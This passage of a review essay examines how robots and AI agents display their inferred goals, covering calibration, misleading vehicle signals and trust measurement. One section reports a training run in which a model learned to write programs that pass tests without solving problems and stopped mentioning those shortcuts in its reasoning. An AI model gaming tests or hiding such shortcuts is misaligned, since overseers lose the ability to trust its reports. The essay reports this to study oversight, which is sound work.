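| The display faithfully shows a wrong guess | Steer against it, or switch the assistance off if the right goal is not on the robot's list | How long the wrong guess lasts before the first push against it, and how often nobody pushes |
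| The guess is right but the display shows low confidence | Let the robot continue, or confirm the guess with a small push | How often people take over needlessly |
| The display does not match what drives the action | Go by the action and stop relying on the display | How often the display and the controller disagree, and how many people notice |

### Wrong guesses, faithfully shown

Operators know their own goal, so they should be able to check a displayed guess easily by comparing one word or one box with what they want. This is much easier than judging an answer to a question they could not have answered themselves, although looking at the display in time is hard.

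We know little about how often they do. None of the shared-control experiments described so far deliberately displayed a confident wrong guess. Mullen and colleagues came closest, with a robot that lost track of its goal halfway through a task, but that tests how people respond to a robot's uncertainty. Belsare and colleagues compared four displays but let wrong guesses arise naturally.

A 2025 study by Belsare and colleagues did create confident errors, though without a display. It compared their own controller, which finds objects with a camera, with a more traditional one that works from a fixed list of goals. In one task the list held two objects, and participants had to grasp a third that stood between them. The traditional controller always had high confidence in one of the wrong objects, and people did significantly better without assistance. As the robot kept alternating between the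 two objects on its list, one participant thought the task was impossible and complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!"

A display might have helped here, depending on its type. A single box around the leading guess would have jumped back and forth between the two listed objects. An operator might have thought the robot was just slow to infer the goal and pushed harder. A rich display, with a box around every candidate, would have shown that the target had no box, so pushing harder could not select it. The 2026 comparison found no measurable advantage for rich displays, but it could not have revealed this advantage because the experimenters had trained the object detector on the task objects.

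The closest test with language-model agents is the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Showing people a list of requirements and assumptions did not help them reject more wrong answers, and it made them more confident in the ones they accepted. Those participants were checking facts they did not know. It is easier for people to check whether an agent has understood their own request, but nobody has yet run the same test for that task.

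### Right guesses with low confidence

An older controlled study tested a location-aware application and a sound-aware one, each with and without information about how it had reached its conclusions. The information improved people's impressions when the application was highly certain, but worsened them when it behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. This is a drawback of showing uncertainty, although people with a worse impression of an application may still accept its correct actions.

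In shared autonomy, a confidence score also differs from a weather forecast because the operator already knows whether the guess is right. An operator who wants the fork and sees "fork, 55%" can use the score to judge how easily the guess could change and, with many controllers, how much help to expect. If a push towards the fork favours it by 3 to 1, as in the earlier example, one push raises 55% to 79%. An operator who took over completely would lose help that this push could have secured.

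For this to work, the number has to mean what it appears to mean. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking confidence estimates against observed accuracy. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes such a check for a system that infers the operator's intent with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The researchers group guesses by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its guesses that were right. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps:

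expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all guesses in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a robot makes 100 guesses, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. It is right in 80% of the first half and 70% of the second. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. Comparing only the overall averages would miss this error, because average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%. If the display had shown 75% for every guess, the calibration error would be zero, but the operator couldn't use the display to tell which guesses were more likely to be right.

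The same researchers examine how corrections to the confidence score change the robot's share of control, and how much control the robot keeps when its command disagrees with the operator's. These measurements matter because an inflated score misleads people reading a display and, in a controller that helps more when it is more confident, also makes a wrong guess harder for the operator to counteract.

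Some scores look like probabilities but are not. In the earlier example with the 2025 controller of Belsare and colleagues, the bottle starts with a score of 0.82 and the can behind it with 0.72. Printed as percentages, these would add up to 154%. If the program rescaled them to add up to 100%, the bottle would get 53% and the can 47%. The first pair of percentages makes the robot look fairly sure about the bottle, and the second makes it look nearly undecided, though both describe the same state of the controller.

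The percentages in the 2026 paper's spoken example add up to 100%, so a listener would naturally interpret them as probabilities. But rich speech left out every object at or below 40%. If the scores are probabilities, all six objects on a cluttered table could fall below that level, and the operator would hear nothing when the robot was least certain.

Experimenters could test whether displayed doubt leads people to take over needlessly by varying how ambiguous the scene is while keeping the robot's guess correct. They would have to fix the robot's share of control, because otherwise the arm would also help less whenever the display showed less confidence. Showing a false confidence level would be easier, but it would make the display unfaithful, so the experiment would answer a different question.

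### Cars that signal one thing and do another

Researchers have tested how pedestrians respond to displays that contradict a driverless car's behaviour. Such a car cannot make eye contact or wave someone across, so designers have proposed lights or symbols that show whether it will stop.

Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, had 18 people walk along a virtual street until an obstacle forced them into the road. A banknote in the middle of the road gave them another reason to step out. The approaching car displayed a green figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. Each person completed 12 trials. For nine people, the display was wrong in the ninth trial, and the car either showed the hand and stopped or showed the green figure and drove on.

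All nine people who saw a faulty display waited, whether it was a green figure on a car that kept coming or a hand on a car that had stopped. In the 207 trials without a fault, everyone had done what the display indicated, so they were clearly using it. But nobody crossed unless the display and the car's movement agreed, which is a sensible rule for a pedestrian.

Ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car all fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Holländer and colleagues suggest that the quick recovery could be a sign of overtrust. It could also be a reasonable response to a display that had been right eight times out of nine, although we think a display should be far more reliable than that before people use it to decide whether to step in front of a car. Seven of the nine people who had seen the fault said afterwards that the car had behaved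 as expected.

The paper also reports that perceived safety and confidence in the car differed significantly between the groups, and attributes this to the fault. But over the whole experiment, the group that saw the fault gave higher ratings, with an average confidence in the car of 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.56 in the other group. The fault cannot explain a difference in that direction, so the evidence that it lowered ratings is the dip in the ninth trial.

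*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) found much riskier behaviour. Participants could walk around freely and see their own bodies in a simulator. A band of white lights around the car pulsed to show that it was yielding. The lights came on 18 times in the first 36 trials, and the car stopped each time. In trial 37, they came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car continued at 48 km/h and reached the participant about three seconds later.

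About 35% of the 53 people in the analysis walked onto the road, some far enough for the simulated car to hit them. They set off as soon as the lights came on and realised too late that the car was not slowing down. The researchers had excluded seven others who repeatedly walked in front of cars that did not stop.

For some participants, the lights normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the others a second after. The researchers expected people used to early lights to step out more often when the lights were wrong, but the first failure showed no significant difference between the groups. In the second failure, 13 trials later, nobody used to early lights stepped out, but some of those used to late lights did (p = .019). The researchers suggest that the early lights had given people time to learn to wait and look for braking. If so, a display that appears before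 the action could encourage checking once people have seen it fail.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Only four or five of the people Holländer and colleagues tested saw the dangerous combination, a green figure on a car that did not stop. Even if each of them had a 35% chance of stepping out, there was a 12% to 18% chance that none would.

We can't apply the 35% figure directly to shared control, because an operator already has a hand on the joystick and usually has more than three seconds and less at risk. But the pedestrians' problem resembles that of an operator who wants the spoon and sees the word "spoon" while the arm moves towards the fork. Knowing their own goal doesn't help the operator, because the display shows that goal. They can find the error only by watching the arm, and the label gives them less reason to watch it.

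### What a goal marker leaves out

A robot's display can read the belief directly from the program that controls the arm, so it will show the right numbers, barring bugs and delays. The display can still give the wrong impression of what the arm is about to do, depending on how the controller uses those numbers.

The controller in the 2026 study acts on the single most likely goal, so a box around that goal describes the robot's command well. The controller in Hoegerman and colleagues' study moves the robot toward an average of the goals, weighted by belief. Suppose a fork, a knife and a spoon lie in a row, 5 cm apart, and the robot's beliefs are as follows.

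| Object | Position | Belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fork | 0 cm | 0.48 |
| Knife | 5 cm | 0.10 |
| Spoon | 10 cm | 0.42 |

The average is 0.10 × 5 + 0.42 × 10 = 4.7 cm, so the arm heads for a point 3 mm from the knife, the object with the lowest probability. A box around the most likely goal would mark the fork. An operator who wanted the fork would see it marked and might let go of the controls. If the probabilities then stayed the same, the arm would end up over the knife.

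Hoegerman and colleagues avoided this by displaying the percentage for every goal. An operator could in principle use these to work out where the arm was heading, but few people will calculate a weighted average while steering. Marking the point the arm is aiming for would be simpler. Belsare and colleagues found that a single box is enough, but their controller was one that a single box describes accurately, so the finding may not hold for a controller that averages across goals.

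A single box also doesn't show how much control the robot has. It looks the same whether the robot contributes a tenth of the command or nearly all of it, but an operator who disagrees with the guess will have a much harder time in the second case.

Researchers can detect this kind of mismatch without participants by recording the displayed goal together with the robot's own command, before blending, and calculating how often the command points closer to another object. If this happens often, operators who learn to distrust the display are right to do so, and improving the display would help more than improving the instructions.

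### When the statement is generated text

When a language-model agent states its plan, it generates the statement as text, the same way it generates everything else, rather than reading it from a stored variable that also controls its actions. The statement may influence what the agent does next, but it may leave out something important, and the agent may not follow it.

Sometimes the problem is how the rest of the system uses the text. In the currency task of He, Demartini and Gadiraju, the model wrote a reasonable plan, but the plan described the agent's actions poorly because the agent carried out only one of the two transactions.

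Training can also make a model's text less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. A model might, for example, write a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the written reasoning as well.

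The model learned to mention shortcuts less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these changes over the course of the run:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

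If the number of shortcuts had risen by the same 26% as the features associated with them, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The reasoning would have omitted 11 of the first 100 and 46 of the later 126. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the number of shortcuts fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the model was improving.

In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the part of the system that gave penalties, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty, rather than training in general, therefore probably caused the fall. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

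Even at the start, before the penalty had much effect, about one shortcut in nine was missing from the written reasoning. At the end, almost two in three still appeared in it. Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding problems, but reasoning that shows no problems is weak evidence that there are none.

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence if the model can adjust it on request. The CoTControl benchmark tests how far models can control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score does not mean that a model's reasoning is misleading in ordinary use, but developers can't rule that out by assuming the model is incapable of it.

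The Google run did not test short restatements of the user's request, which are a different kind of text. But similar pressure could arise if developers trained an agent on whether users approved its restatements. The training would reward wording that users accept, regardless of what the agent did afterwards. Developers could reduce the problem by also checking whether the agent's later actions match the approved restatement.

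Experimenters can test a statement by changing something that affects the action and checking whether the statement changes too. In the aquarium task of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, they could run the agent twice, once with the box for Washington residents already ticked and once without. If the agent returned different prices but gave the same statement of how it had understood the request, the statement left out something that had determined the answer. Comparing the statement with the log of actions would catch other mismatches, such as the missing currency transaction.

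Users can't run such tests on every request. When the outcome matters, they should check the record of what the agent did, such as the list of completed transfers, and use the stated plan to decide what to look for.

### Why more trust may not mean better-placed trust

A higher trust rating is an improvement if people had trusted a good system too little, but it doesn't show that they can tell when to rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling, and is not linearly related to trust. For example, people may rely on a system they don't fully trust because it saves time or effort.

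Reported trust can also rise without any change in how well a machine works. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot made errors during construction-style tasks and then apologised with facial expressions and sound. Trust recovered in the delivery task and partly recovered in an information-gathering task. Ratings of the robot's communication recovered strongly, ratings of its competence recovered only partly, and ratings of its decision-making recovered least. People distinguished to some extent between how well the robot communicated and how well it worked, but a single overall score would have hidden this.

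When people give the rating also matters. In the experiment with the band of lights, trust was higher when the lights were on and fell to about 2 out of 10 when the lights were wrong. This trust looks well calibrated, but participants gave each rating after the car had passed, by which time about a third of them had already walked onto the road.

Suppose a robot guesses the operator's goal correctly 90% of the time. Without a display, operators let the robot act on 60% of its guesses, and with a display, 80%. In both cases, they accept right and wrong guesses at the same rate. Out of 100 guesses, 10 are wrong, so the number of wrong guesses they accept rises from 6 to 8. Operators would probably report more trust and less effort, even though the display hadn't helped them tell right guesses from wrong ones.

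This might still be a good trade, because operators also accept 72 correct guesses instead of 54, a gain of 18 for two extra errors. The display is worthwhile as long as the harm from accepting a wrong guess is less than nine times the benefit of accepting a correct one. That is probably true if the robot fetches a fork instead of a spoon, but may not be if it tips over a pan of hot soup.

Defenders of displays can fairly reply that this example leaves out the main benefit of a display. Operators can see when the guess is wrong, so they should accept wrong guesses less often. Suppose acceptance rises to 85% for correct guesses and falls to 35% for wrong ones.

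| Per 100 guesses | Overall acceptance | Correct guesses accepted | Errors accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No display | 60% | 54 | 6 |
| Display that raises acceptance equally | 80% | 72 | 8 |
| Display that also exposes errors | 80% | 76.5 | 3.5 |

Both displays raise overall acceptance to 80%, but one increases accepted errors by a third and the other cuts them by more than 40%. Brooks and Szafir's study reported only overall acceptance, so we can't tell which kind of display it tested.

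Experimenters can distinguish the effects by reporting acceptance separately for right and wrong guesses. They should also report how long a wrong guess lasts before the operator first pushes against it, because an operator who accepts a wrong guess for half a second loses little. To measure trust, they should ask participants to rate it before they can see how the action turns out.

Wrong guesses are hard to study mainly because a robot that works well makes few of them. In the 2026 sorting task, 25 people moved three objects each, so a robot that was right 90% of the time would make only seven or eight wrong guesses per display. An acceptance rate of 60% based on so few guesses would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. A study would need about 60 wrong guesses with the display and 60 without it to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 35%.

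Making the robot less reliable would produce these errors more quickly but also change how people behave. In the Yale experiment with coloured shapes, people corrected a reliable robot earlier than an unreliable one, so results from a robot that is wrong half the time may not apply to one that is wrong a tenth of the time. Repeating the error with the same people can also change their behaviour, as some of the pedestrians became more careful after the first failure. A cleaner design would give each participant a long run of correct guesses and then one confident mistake, as in the experiment with the lights. It would need about 120 people, several times as many as most studies of shared control have recruited.
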